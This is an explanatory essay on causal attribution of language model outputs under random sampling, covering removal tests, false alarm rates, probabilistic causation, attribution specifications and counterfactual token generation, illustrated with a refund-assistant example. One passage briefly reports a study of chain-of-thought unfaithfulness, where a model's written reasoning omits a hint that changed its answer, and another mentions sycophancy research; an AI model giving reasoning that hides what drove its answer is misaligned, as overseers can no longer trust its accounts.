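# Attributing language model outputs to prompts and training data when decoding is random

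## Where randomness enters and why it troubles attribution

A large language model is a computer program that takes a prompt, which may contain a question, instructions or whole documents, and continues it piece by piece. Most systems in use choose each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Attribution means tracing an output back to what produced it. An insurer may want to know which clause in a file led an assistant to refuse a claim, and a newspaper may want to know whether a model's answer depended on one of the paper's articles.

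The insurer is asking about part of the prompt, while the newspaper is asking about the training data, the text from which the model learned. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the methods for answering these two questions have much in common, although separate research communities developed them. Both use a removal test, or ablation, in which the investigator removes or replaces one part and sees what changes. An early version for inputs was the occlusion method of 2014, which covered patches of an image with grey squares and measured how the model's prediction changed. The equivalent for training data is leave-one-out retraining, which statisticians were already using in the 1980s. The investigator trains one model on all the data and another on all but one example, then compares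 their performance. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the paper notes that many later methods are approximations that need less, so a flaw in the removal test is a problem for those methods too.

Removal tests are now common in work on language models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) evaluates whether models can report which information their answers relied on, and one of its baselines uses the criterion that a piece of information should be named only if the answer would change without it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, study how models respond to user pushback by comparing conversations that contain one scripted user line with matched controls that lack it. Asking whether "the answer would change" assumes that there is a single answer the model would give, and there usually isn't one when the model samples its outputs.

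### From a prompt to a text

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. The model first condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, here h = (1.0, 0.5). Each candidate token i has its own learned list wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its logit is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. For the token that looks up the customer's order, w = (2.0, 1.0) and b = 0, so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

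Logits can be negative and do not sum to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, the number that divides the logits before sampling. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens and a high one spreads it out. In the toy example the logits stay the same throughout, and only T varies:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
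|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Randomness first enters at the sampler, the routine that picks a token. The sampler gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. At temperature 1, the lookup token covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and the escalation token covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.4 results in an order lookup and a draw of 0.7 results in an escalation. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

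The system then appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the whole calculation. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a complete output y given a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for all possible outputs, given one input and one set of decoding settings. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a command that looks up an order differs by a few tokens from one that hands the dispute to a human, and two runs that draw different commands have different histories from then on.

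### Sampling noise, numerical noise and training noise

Sampling noise is variation in the output that comes from drawing tokens at random. It is there by design, and an operator can turn it off. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually picks the most likely token every time instead (greedy decoding), which requires no random numbers.

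Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise but does not guarantee identical outputs, because numerical noise remains. This is variation in the computed probabilities themselves. It arises because computers round their arithmetic and because the way a server groups requests can change the order of additions. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an exception with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks "butter", and the rest of the recipe may change too.

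Temperature zero is also not always available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that users of one current model must omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. As of July 2025, Microsoft listed temperature among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on Azure. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the same general rule, with an exception for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning setting is "none". Some providers let users fix the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, which in principle makes a sampled run repeatable. But Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to return the same response and does not guarantee deterministic output. Even where temperature zero is available, it may be the wrong setting to study. If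 the assistant that dealt with the customer was sampling, a greedy run tests a differently configured system and may hide or exaggerate the effect of a sentence.

Training is also a source of randomness. It usually starts from random initial weights (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and goes through the data in a random order, so two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will not be identical. This does not affect questions about the prompt, because the same trained model processes both versions, but it matters when the counterfactual is a retrained model. If someone removes an article from the training data, retrains the model and gets a different answer, the cause may be the missing article or the new seed. Decoding at temperature zero does not resolve this ambiguity, because the two models differ before either produces a token.

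### A refund request

Suppose an assistant receives a customer's refund request together with a 20-sentence document about the case. It answers "approve" with probability 0.5, "refuse" with probability 0.3 and "escalate" with probability 0.2. Removing one of the sentences, S, changes these probabilities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. S therefore raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of refusal by the same amount.

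The assistant approved the refund this time, and someone wants to know why. The recorded output is the text it produced. The outcome is the feature of that text that needs explaining, here the answer category rather than the exact wording.

The obvious test is to delete a sentence, run the assistant again and see whether the answer changes. Take a sentence with no influence at all, say a line giving the shop's opening hours. Deleting it leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Draw one answer before the deletion and one after. Both are "approve" with probability 0.5² = 0.25, both "refuse" with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and both "escalate" with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The two answers differ with probability

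1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

When there is no effect, the test gives a false alarm nearly two times in three. In general, the false alarm rate is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is low only when one probability is close to 1. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, it is still almost 10 percent.

An investigator who already has the recorded "approve" needs only one new draw per deletion. When the deleted sentence is irrelevant, that draw is something other than "approve" half the time. If the 19 sentences besides S are all irrelevant, a single pass through the document will flag between nine and ten of them on average. An investigator who stops there will have a long list of causes, nearly all of them spurious.

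The problem is worse if the outcome is the exact text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, B, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A text of N tokens then has roughly Bᴺ effective alternatives. For Llama models at temperature 1, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant cut B from as much as 12 to about 1.2 at the start of the output. Even if B stayed at 1.2, a 100-token text would have about 83 million alternatives. B usually falls further as a text goes on, but at 1.05 a 300-token answer would still have about two million. These are orders of magnitude, not exact odds, because a few favoured texts can carry a good share of the probability and repeat more often than the count suggests. For most long answers, though, two draws will almost never match word for word, so the false alarm rate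 is close to 1 whatever one deletes.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, generates pairs of texts from prompts that differ in a single concept. Under random decoding, the two texts often had entirely different storylines and few words in common, so the benchmark uses deterministic decoding. Its documentation mentions averaging over several counterfactual texts as an alternative.

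Choosing a coarser outcome helps, because differently worded answers can still reach the same decision. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which final answers, such as a multiple-choice letter, varied much less from run to run than the text around them. But the false alarm rate in the refund example is 0.62 even though its outcome has only three categories.

### Missing a real effect

The one-draw test can also miss a real effect. If the investigator deletes S, the sentence that does matter, the assistant still approves the refund with probability 0.3. When it does, the investigator sees "approve" both before and after the deletion and wrongly concludes that S had no effect.

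Together, the two errors make the test almost uninformative. With one draw before and one after, deleting S produces a different answer with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.66, and deleting the opening hours does so with probability 0.62. A change in the answer is thus almost equally likely whether deleting the sentence shifts 20 percentage points of probability or none. Given that the first answer was the recorded "approve", the probabilities of a change are 0.7 for S and 0.5 for the opening hours. That gap is somewhat larger, but one observation is still weak evidence for telling the two sentences apart.

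One published example of this kind of comparison is *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines cases where a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Part of the study selects cases where the sampled answer was wrong without the hint and matched the hint when it was present. If the model already gave the hinted answer some of the time, some of those cases would have met the condition by chance. The paper is careful to treat as established only that the sampled answer differed in the hinted condition, and it presents any account of how the reasoning came about as an inference. Huang and Zhang instead measure how often answers flip with and without the user's line, using about 760,000 replays across eleven models.

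### What the randomness leaves alone

A sampled output can still have causes, and we may still be able to identify them. For a given model and settings, the prompt determines the probabilities, and the sampler draws from them. Joshi and colleagues describe a language model as a conditional distribution p(y | x) rather than a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that causal analysis should represent the model as a nondeterministic system from the start.

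The sampled output is random, but the same input always gives the same output distribution, apart from numerical noise, as long as the provider doesn't change the model or its settings. Deleting S always moves the assistant's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, even when the customer still gets the refund.

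## Restating the removal test for outputs that vary

The removal test is much older than language models, and its classic form assumes one output per input. John Stuart Mill set it out in *A System of Logic* (1843) as the method of difference. *Mill's Methods of Discovery*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the rule in modern wording. If a phenomenon occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases share every circumstance except one, then the circumstance that differs is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. In Mill's example, circumstances B and C produce effects b and c. If adding A changes the result to a, b and c, then "it is certain" that A was at least part of the cause of a.

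One pair of cases can give certainty only if B and C, without A, would produce just *b* and *c* every time. If they sometimes produced *a* as well, A might not have caused it. Hofmann and Baumgartner (2011), in *Determinism and the Method of Difference*, state the assumption formally. In a deterministic causal structure, two situations that agree on every factor with no cause inside the structure must also agree on all the other factors ("same cause, same effect"). Hofmann and Baumgartner also argue that a single pair can mislead even in a deterministic structure with perfectly matched cases, so determinism is necessary for Mill's certainty but not sufficient.

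Lawyers use a similar test, the but-for test, to decide whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. It needs no second case, because it concerns what would have happened on one occasion, but it assumes that something definite would have happened. Civil courts often decide this on the balance of probabilities, where the probability usually expresses the court's uncertainty about a single answer. Without S, the assistant approves the refund with probability 0.3, so there may be no single answer to whether it would have approved the refund but for S.

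Comparing one run that includes a sentence in the prompt with one that omits it cannot show that the sentence changed the output. If the sampler's random draws are not counted among the circumstances, the same prompt can give different texts, so the outputs might have differed without the deletion. If the draws are counted, the process is deterministic, since, as Beckers notes, the same prompt with the same draws gives the same text. But two ordinary runs then differ in their draws as well as in the deleted sentence, and Mill's method requires cases that differ in only one circumstance.

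### A determinism premise in so many words

Mill leaves his assumption implicit, but the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch states his openly. Pietsch's variational induction is a modern version of Mill's approach, in which an investigator varies the circumstances of a phenomenon and observes which variations change it. If an investigator flips one switch and leaves all the others alone, the switch is relevant to a ceiling light if the light turns on, and irrelevant, at least against that background, if the light stays as it was. In *Big Data and Causation*, a reply to objections by Galli (2023), Pietsch lists "strict determinism" among his premises. A single contrary observation is then enough to rule out a claim of relevance or irrelevance for the background in question.

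Under this premise, we cannot use the strict rule to decide whether any of the 20 sentences in the refund assistant's document affects the answer. In ten runs on the full document, S is present every time, but only about five of the answers will be approvals, and each of the others is an exception to the claim that S brings about approval in this document. We also cannot call a sentence irrelevant, because deleting even the shop's opening hours will change the answer in some pairs of runs. An investigator who runs only one pair will reach a conclusion, but only because they stop before the exceptions appear.

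In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models learn which words make a difference to which others. He acknowledges that the basic framework is deterministic but says it can be generalised. For a language model, a circumstance makes a difference if changing it changes the probability distribution for the next token. He treats randomised controlled trials as a statistical variant of Mill's method, since a trial compares the average result in a treated group with the average in a comparable placebo group.

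An investigator can take the same step for complete outputs by treating the output distribution, rather than a single text, as the prompt's result. Elimination tests presuppose one result per input, and the distribution meets this requirement because it stays the same from run to run. By Mill's reasoning, if two prompts differ only in S and their output distributions differ, then S made the difference.

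Comparing distributions instead of single outputs has two drawbacks. First, computing or estimating a distribution takes more work than reading one output. Second, irrelevance becomes a matter of degree. Every token enters the model's calculation, so deleting the opening hours will in practice shift the probability of approval slightly, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.4998. On a strict reading, every sentence in the document would be a cause, so the investigator has to decide beforehand how large a shift is worth reporting.

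### Causes as changes in probability

Philosophers had their own reasons to stop requiring that a cause always produce its effect. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970), Patrick Suppes started from the idea that a cause precedes its effect and raises its probability. These conditions are not enough, because storms are more likely after a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't cause them. Suppes therefore ruled out a candidate cause if an earlier event accounts for the correlation, as the drop in air pressure does here.

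Judea Pearl's work on causal models centres on intervention. P(storm | do(needle falls)) is the probability of a storm when someone forces the needle down, which does not affect the weather. The difference between observing and intervening matters for attribution too. Suppose the shop searches its logs and finds that the assistant approves more refunds when the document mentions damage. Customers who mention damage may also attach photographs, and the photographs may be causing the extra approvals. Deleting only the sentence about damage from one document is an intervention, so it avoids this problem. Beckers shows that observing and intervening give the same probabilities for the prompt as a whole, because nothing else in his causal model of a language model influences the prompt. That result does not extend to a single sentence that tends to appear alongside others.

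The restated removal test is then a subtraction. For an outcome o,

effect of S on o = P(o | do(prompt with S)) − P(o | do(prompt without S)).

In the refund example the effect is +0.2 for "approve", −0.2 for "refuse" and 0 for "escalate".

David Lewis reached a similar position starting from counterfactuals. In the postscripts to his paper "Causation" (1986), he allowed that one event causes another if, without the first, the chance of the second would have been much lower. This is the but-for test applied to chances. Whether a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 counts as "much" is open to argument, which is a good reason to report the numbers along with any verdict. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic accounts of what causation is cannot satisfactorily explain why techniques of causal inference succeed. An attribution doesn't have to settle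 that dispute, because whether deleting S lowers the probability of approval doesn't depend on what causation is.

### When a cause makes its effect less likely

The standard objection to Suppes is that some causes lower the probability of their effects. A golfer's ball is heading for the green when it hits a branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a hole-in-one less likely, but here it helped cause one. Suppes discussed a similar case and credited it to Deborah Rosen.

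One reply is to describe the cause more finely, since hitting the branch at exactly that angle made the hole very likely. This works, but after the fact someone can find a suitably fine description for almost any outcome. Lewis instead allowed causes to work through chains, in which each event raises the chance of the next even if the first does not raise the chance of the last. Using this account requires knowing the intermediate events. Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that the comparison should hold the effect's other causes fixed, which removes cases where a cause appears to lower the effect's chance only because of some correlated circumstance. Deleting a sentence from an otherwise unchanged document already holds many of those other causes fixed. Holding them fixed doesn't help with the golf ball, because hitting the branch can itself send the ball toward the hole or away from it.

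A sentence can also count against an output in some runs and in favor of it in others. Suppose a sentence in the document says that the customer has made six refund claims this year, and including it lowers the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.5. In most runs the claims count against the customer, but in a few the assistant treats them as a sign of loyalty and approves for that reason. The test correctly finds that the sentence makes approval less likely, but this does not show that the sentence played no part in a particular approval.

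For attribution, it is therefore best to separate the question of why the model tends to do something from the question of why it did so on a particular occasion. The restated test directly answers the first question, which is about the model's output probabilities, but the second is about a single draw from them. The subtraction for S is 20 percentage points whether the recorded answer was "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", so it cannot by itself explain what was special about the recorded run. Determining what that run would have produced without S requires further assumptions about how the actual and imagined runs share their random numbers.

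An auditor reviewing the assistant usually wants to know how much S changes the probability of an output, so "S raises the probability of approval by 20 points in this document" is a legitimate answer. A customer complaining about a refusal usually wants to know whether S caused that particular output. The test measures only the change in probability, so it doesn't support a claim like "The customer got the refund because of S."

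### A specification to write before any run

Even the question about tendencies is incomplete until the investigator specifies which probabilities to compare. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes five entries that together define what an attribution means: the model score, what stays fixed, the output explained, the generative process, and the features eligible for credit or blame. Nguyen developed the framework for feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for its contribution, but it suits removal tests just as well.

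The model score is the quantity that may change when a sentence is removed. It could be a token's logit, probability or log probability. Nguyen tested whether this choice matters, using 120 questions from a public dataset and a method called Integrated Gradients. The method adds up the model's sensitivity to each token as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real prompt. For the same output token, the three scores ranked the prompt tokens considerably differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

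Only part of this applies to deletion. If an investigator deletes one sentence at a time and ranks the sentences by the output's probability after each deletion, taking logarithms changes the apparent size of the effects but not their order. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and a fall from 0.005 to 0.003 are identical in logarithms, though the first is a hundred times larger in percentage points. Using logits instead can also change the order, because a token's probability depends on the logits of competing tokens as well as its own.

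The investigator keeps the model version, the decoding settings and the rest of the prompt fixed, and may also fix text that the model has already written. Suppose the investigator scores only the word "approved" and fixes the preceding words, "I am pleased to say that your refund is". S will seem to have almost no effect, because those words already show that the refund was approved.

A removal test may also need to specify whether the model's internal choices are held fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The contributions that Integrated Gradients assigns should add up to the total change in the score. When Nguyen recomputed the routing at every step of the calculation, the median discrepancy between the sum and the total change was 47 percent, even with 200 steps. With the routing frozen, it was 17 percent. A removal test on a deployed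 assistant should normally recompute the routing, because the assistant would do so if the real document had lacked the sentence.

The output being explained can be one token, a passage or the complete answer. The generative process covers how the system turns probabilities into text, including the temperature and any limits on which tokens it can sample. The same assistant needs separate specifications for sampling at temperature 1 and for greedy decoding.

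Eligible features are the parts whose contribution is in question, here the 20 sentences. Including the model's own earlier words can draw credit away from the prompt. Listing sentences one by one can also hide their influence, as Pietsch's example of a desert traveller shows. One enemy poisons the traveller's water and another makes a hole in the bottle. Either act alone would still leave the traveller dead, so removing just one makes no difference. Similarly, if two sentences in the refund document both report that the item arrived broken, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both may sharply reduce approvals. For this reason Pietsch (2016), in *A difference-making account of causation*, makes causal statements relative to a background. An investigator who suspects duplicates can list the pair as a single feature.

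### Rescoring is not regenerating

To measure how a deletion affects a complete answer, an investigator can either compute the probability of the recorded text under the shortened prompt or let the model write new answers. Nguyen warns that these methods are not interchangeable because they address different questions. To find which parts of the prompt support the text the model actually wrote, the investigator has to rescore that text rather than generate a new answer.

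Rescoring and regenerating can't substitute for each other. Rescoring measures how well the shortened prompt supports one particular text, but it provides little information about the other texts that would have led to the same decision. Regenerating measures how often the decision comes out the same way, though the new texts may never match the recorded wording. People may be tempted to use rescoring in place of regenerating because it requires no new text.

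### Choosing the outcome

Nguyen's entry for the output leaves room for a choice that matters a great deal under sampling, namely how coarsely to describe the answer. The outcome can be an exact string, a category such as "approve", or a behaviour such as promising money that the shop's policy does not allow. A category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that belong to it:

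P(category | prompt) = Σ P(y | prompt), over all texts y in the category.

Deleting a sentence can redistribute probability among these texts and leave the sum unchanged. It would then affect the string but not the category.

How much S explains an approval also depends on the alternative outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes accounts on which causal claims have the form "c causes e rather than e*". Including S in the document raises the odds of approval over refusal from 0.6 to 1.67, a factor of about 2.8. It raises the odds of approval over escalation from 1.5 to 2.5, a factor of about 1.7. S therefore helps explain why the customer got a refund rather than a refusal more than it helps explain why the case did not go to a human.

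Categories and behaviours need a rule for sorting texts, and the labeller who applies it will make mistakes. Suppose the labeller correctly recognises 90 percent of approvals and 90 percent of non-approvals. The measured effect of S then shrinks from 20 points to 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.16, or 16 points. This shrinkage is tolerable if the error rates are the same for both prompts. If the labeller knows which answers came from the shortened document and judges them differently, the labels can create an effect where there is none. The sorting rule should therefore be written down before the first run, and the labeller should not see which prompt produced each answer.

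### Choosing the replacement

Nguyen's five entries don't include a separate one for what, if anything, replaces the removed sentence, so a removal test needs a sixth. Deleting the sentence is the simplest option, but it shortens the document and can leave a later "this" with nothing to refer to. Masking it with a marker such as "[removed]" preserves the document's structure, but the marker adds information, and a redaction in a refund case might well make an assistant escalate more often. Neutral text of similar length avoids both problems if it really is neutral, which the investigator can check by trying several versions.

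Each option compares the original with a different alternative. Suppose S is a report that the item arrived damaged. Deleting it lowers the probability of approval to 0.3, an effect of 20 percentage points. Replacing it with "The item arrived undamaged" might lower the probability to 0.1, an effect of 40 percentage points. Both figures are correct, because the first compares a report of damage with no report and the second compares it with a denial.

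An investigator who has no reason to prefer one alternative can average over several:

effect = P(o | original) − Σ w(r) P(o | prompt with replacement r),

where the weights w(r) add up to one. If three equally weighted replacements give approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.35, their average is 0.25 and the effect is 25 points. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd replacement, but the weights are still a choice, and they belong in the specification with the list of replacements.

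### Two specifications for the same refund

Suppose the recorded answer begins "Dear Ms Okafor" and goes on to approve the refund. Besides S, the document contains a sentence N that gives the customer's name. With N present the model writes the name with probability 0.9, and without N the probability is 0.0001. Deleting N changes nothing else. Deleting S lowers the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.3 but does not affect how the assistant words an approval. Two investigators delete the same sentences and work from different specifications:

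| Entry | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | Log probability of the recorded text | Probability of approval |
| What stays fixed | Model, settings, other sentences, recorded text | Model, settings, other sentences |
| Output explained | Exact string | Answer category |
| Generative process | Sampling at temperature 1; rescore the recorded text | Sampling at temperature 1; generate new answers |
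| Eligible features | The 20 sentences | The 20 sentences |
| Replacement | Deletion | Deletion |
| Effect of S | 0.51 | 20 percentage points |
| Effect of N | 9.1 | 0 |

The figures under A are differences in natural logarithms, ln(0.5/0.3) for S and ln(0.9/0.0001) for N. Specification A ranks the name far above S, while specification B gives the name no effect. Neither investigator is wrong. A privacy officer who wants to know how the customer's name got into the letter needs A, and a manager who wants to know what makes the assistant pay out needs B. If the manager saw only the ranking from A, she might spend her time on the one sentence that doesn't affect the decision.

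## Asking what one particular output would have been

The assistant approved the refund on the full document, and an investigator wants to know what it would have answered on that occasion without S. New runs on the document without S end in approval with probability 0.3, refusal with probability 0.5 and escalation with probability 0.2. These probabilities are not conditioned on the original answer, "approve", which the investigator already knows.

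The recorded answer may be evidence about the sampler's random draw. A draw that strongly favoured approval might have led to approval with the shorter document too, but a draw that only just favoured it might not have. So the investigator needs to know the draw and what the sampler would have done with it under different probabilities.

Judea Pearl treats counterfactuals as a third level of causal question, beyond observing and intervening. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a hospital. Choosing treatments for new patients shows how each treatment changes the recovery rate, but not whether a patient who recovered on one would have recovered on the other, since nobody can treat the same episode of illness twice. Similarly, deleting S and drawing new answers is an intervention, while asking what the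 recorded approval would have been without S is a counterfactual question.

### Infer the noise, change the prompt, run it forward

Pearl's method for counterfactuals needs a structural causal model. Such a model writes each quantity as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, so that all the randomness sits in the noise and everything else follows by calculation. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write a language model in this form. At step i, the network turns the text so far into a distribution Dᵢ over possible next tokens, and the sampler combines Dᵢ with noise Uᵢ to pick the token Tᵢ:

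Dᵢ = f(text so far)

Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

The usual description of a model specifies only that the token Tᵢ comes from the distribution Dᵢ. The function g also specifies which token results from each combination of noise and distribution, including distributions that never arose in the actual run.

Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps. First, the investigator infers the noise, keeping only the values that could have produced the recorded output and weighting them by their probability. Second, the investigator intervenes, in this case by deleting S from the prompt. Third, the investigator predicts the output by running the model on the changed prompt with the inferred noise. The prediction is a single text if the exact noise was recorded, and a distribution over texts otherwise.

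To keep the refund arithmetic short, assume that the assistant gives its decision as a single token, so that only one draw matters.

### Why the output probabilities leave the answer open

Many different functions g produce the same output distribution. Imagine that each run's noise settles what the assistant would answer with S and also what it would answer without S. Runs then fall into four kinds, a construction that Beckers uses for a model with two possible outputs. Here are two samplers that divide the runs differently:

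| What the noise leads to | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with or without S | 0.3 | 0 |
| Approval only with S | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Approval only without S | 0 | 0.3 |
| No approval either way | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both samplers approve 50 percent of the time with S and 30 percent of the time without it. An investigator could run each prompt a million times and still not tell the samplers apart, because each run shows the output for only one of the two prompts. But the probability that S was needed for the recorded approval is 40 percent under sampler A (0.2 out of 0.5) and 100 percent under sampler B.

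The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both in fact occurred. Let p be the probability of approval with S, q the probability without it, and a the share of runs whose noise leads to approval either way. The probability of necessity is then (p − a)/p. The share a cannot be larger than p or q. It also cannot be smaller than p + q − 1, because two groups of runs that add up to more than the total must overlap. Putting these limits into the formula gives the bounds that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2000:

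max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the lower bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The upper bound is 1, because 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 exceeds the cap. Samplers A and B are at the two ends of this range.

Anyone who can rerun the assistant can estimate these bounds, because they need only two probabilities and hold for categories of long texts as well as for single tokens. They won't always settle a dispute, since a range from 0.4 to 1 is compatible with either verdict on the balance of probabilities. The lower bound rises above one half only if deleting the sentence more than halves the probability of the outcome. If deleting S had cut approvals from 0.5 to 0.1, the range would be 0.8 to 1, and S would count as necessary under any sampler. The bounds can also show that a sentence was probably not necessary. If a deletion lowers the probability from 0.95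 to 0.94, the upper bound is 0.06/0.95, or about 6 percent.

For the shop's opening hours, p and q are both 0.5, and the range runs from 0 to 1. This is wider than necessary because the bounds don't use the fact that the prompt affects a language model's sampler only through the distributions it is given. If deleting the opening hours leaves every distribution unchanged, the same noise must give the same answer.

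### Keeping the draw and changing the probabilities

Narrowing the range further requires choosing a function g. The simplest is inverse-transform sampling, the familiar method in which a random number u falls into one token's stretch of the interval from 0 to 1. With the order approve, refuse, escalate, the stretches are as follows:

| | Approve | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
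| Without S | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |

Because the recorded output was "approve", u must have been below 0.5. Without S, values from 0 to 0.3 still lead to approval, so approval has probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Values from 0.3 to 0.5 lead to refusal, so refusal has probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and escalation has probability 0.

Suppose refuse and escalate are swapped in the order. Without S, approval still covers 0 to 0.3, but escalation now covers 0.3 to 0.5. The counterfactual probabilities become 0.6 for approve, 0 for refuse and 0.4 for escalate, even though the model and both output distributions are the same and only the numbering of the tokens has changed.

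The Gumbel-max method doesn't use an order. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate as −ln(−ln u) from a uniform u, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. One possible draw for the refund looks like this:

| | Noise | Total with S | Total without S |
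|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.8 | ln 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.11 | ln 0.3 + 0.8 = −0.40 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | ln 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.70 | ln 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.19 |
| Escalate | 0.1 | ln 0.2 + 0.1 = −1.51 | ln 0.2 + 0.1 = −1.51 |

With this noise, the assistant approves the refund if S is present and refuses it otherwise. Deleting S always lowers the total for "approve" by 0.51 and raises the total for "refuse" by 0.51. The assistant therefore still approves after the deletion only if the total for "approve" had exceeded the total for "refuse" by more than 1.02 and the total for "escalate" by more than 0.51.

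To find how often that happens, we can use a formula that Lorberbom and colleagues prove. If p and q are now the full distributions with and without S, the probability that shared Gumbel noise gives the same token i both times is

1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)), summing over all other tokens j.

For "approve", the two terms in the sum are max(0.3/0.5, 0.5/0.3) = 1.667 and max(0.2/0.5, 0.2/0.3) = 0.667, so the probability is 1/(1 + 1.667 + 0.667) = 0.3. The same formula gives 0.3 for "refuse" and 1/6, or 0.167, for "escalate". The other entries in the table below follow from the row and column totals, which must match the two output distributions.

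| Answer with S | Approve without S | Refuse without S | Escalate without S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The recorded answer puts us in the top row. Dividing that row by 0.5 gives counterfactual probabilities of 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07.

All the shared-noise results so far give a probability of necessity of 0.4, the lower bound, but other reasonable samplers can give a different value. Some programs sort the tokens by probability before drawing, which is a convenient way to implement top-p sampling. With S, "approve" is the most likely token and covers 0 to 0.5. Without S, "refuse" is the most likely token and covers the same interval. Every recorded approval would therefore have been a refusal without S, so the probability of necessity is 1.

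| How the two runs relate | Approve | Refuse | Escalate | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent redraw | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Shared u; order approve, refuse, escalate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shared u; order approve, escalate, refuse | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared u; likeliest token first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Counterfactual stability

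With the sorting sampler, deleting S would also turn every recorded refusal into an approval, even though it makes refusals more likely overall. A refusal with S means that u was between 0.5 and 0.8, and without S, values in that range produce "approve".

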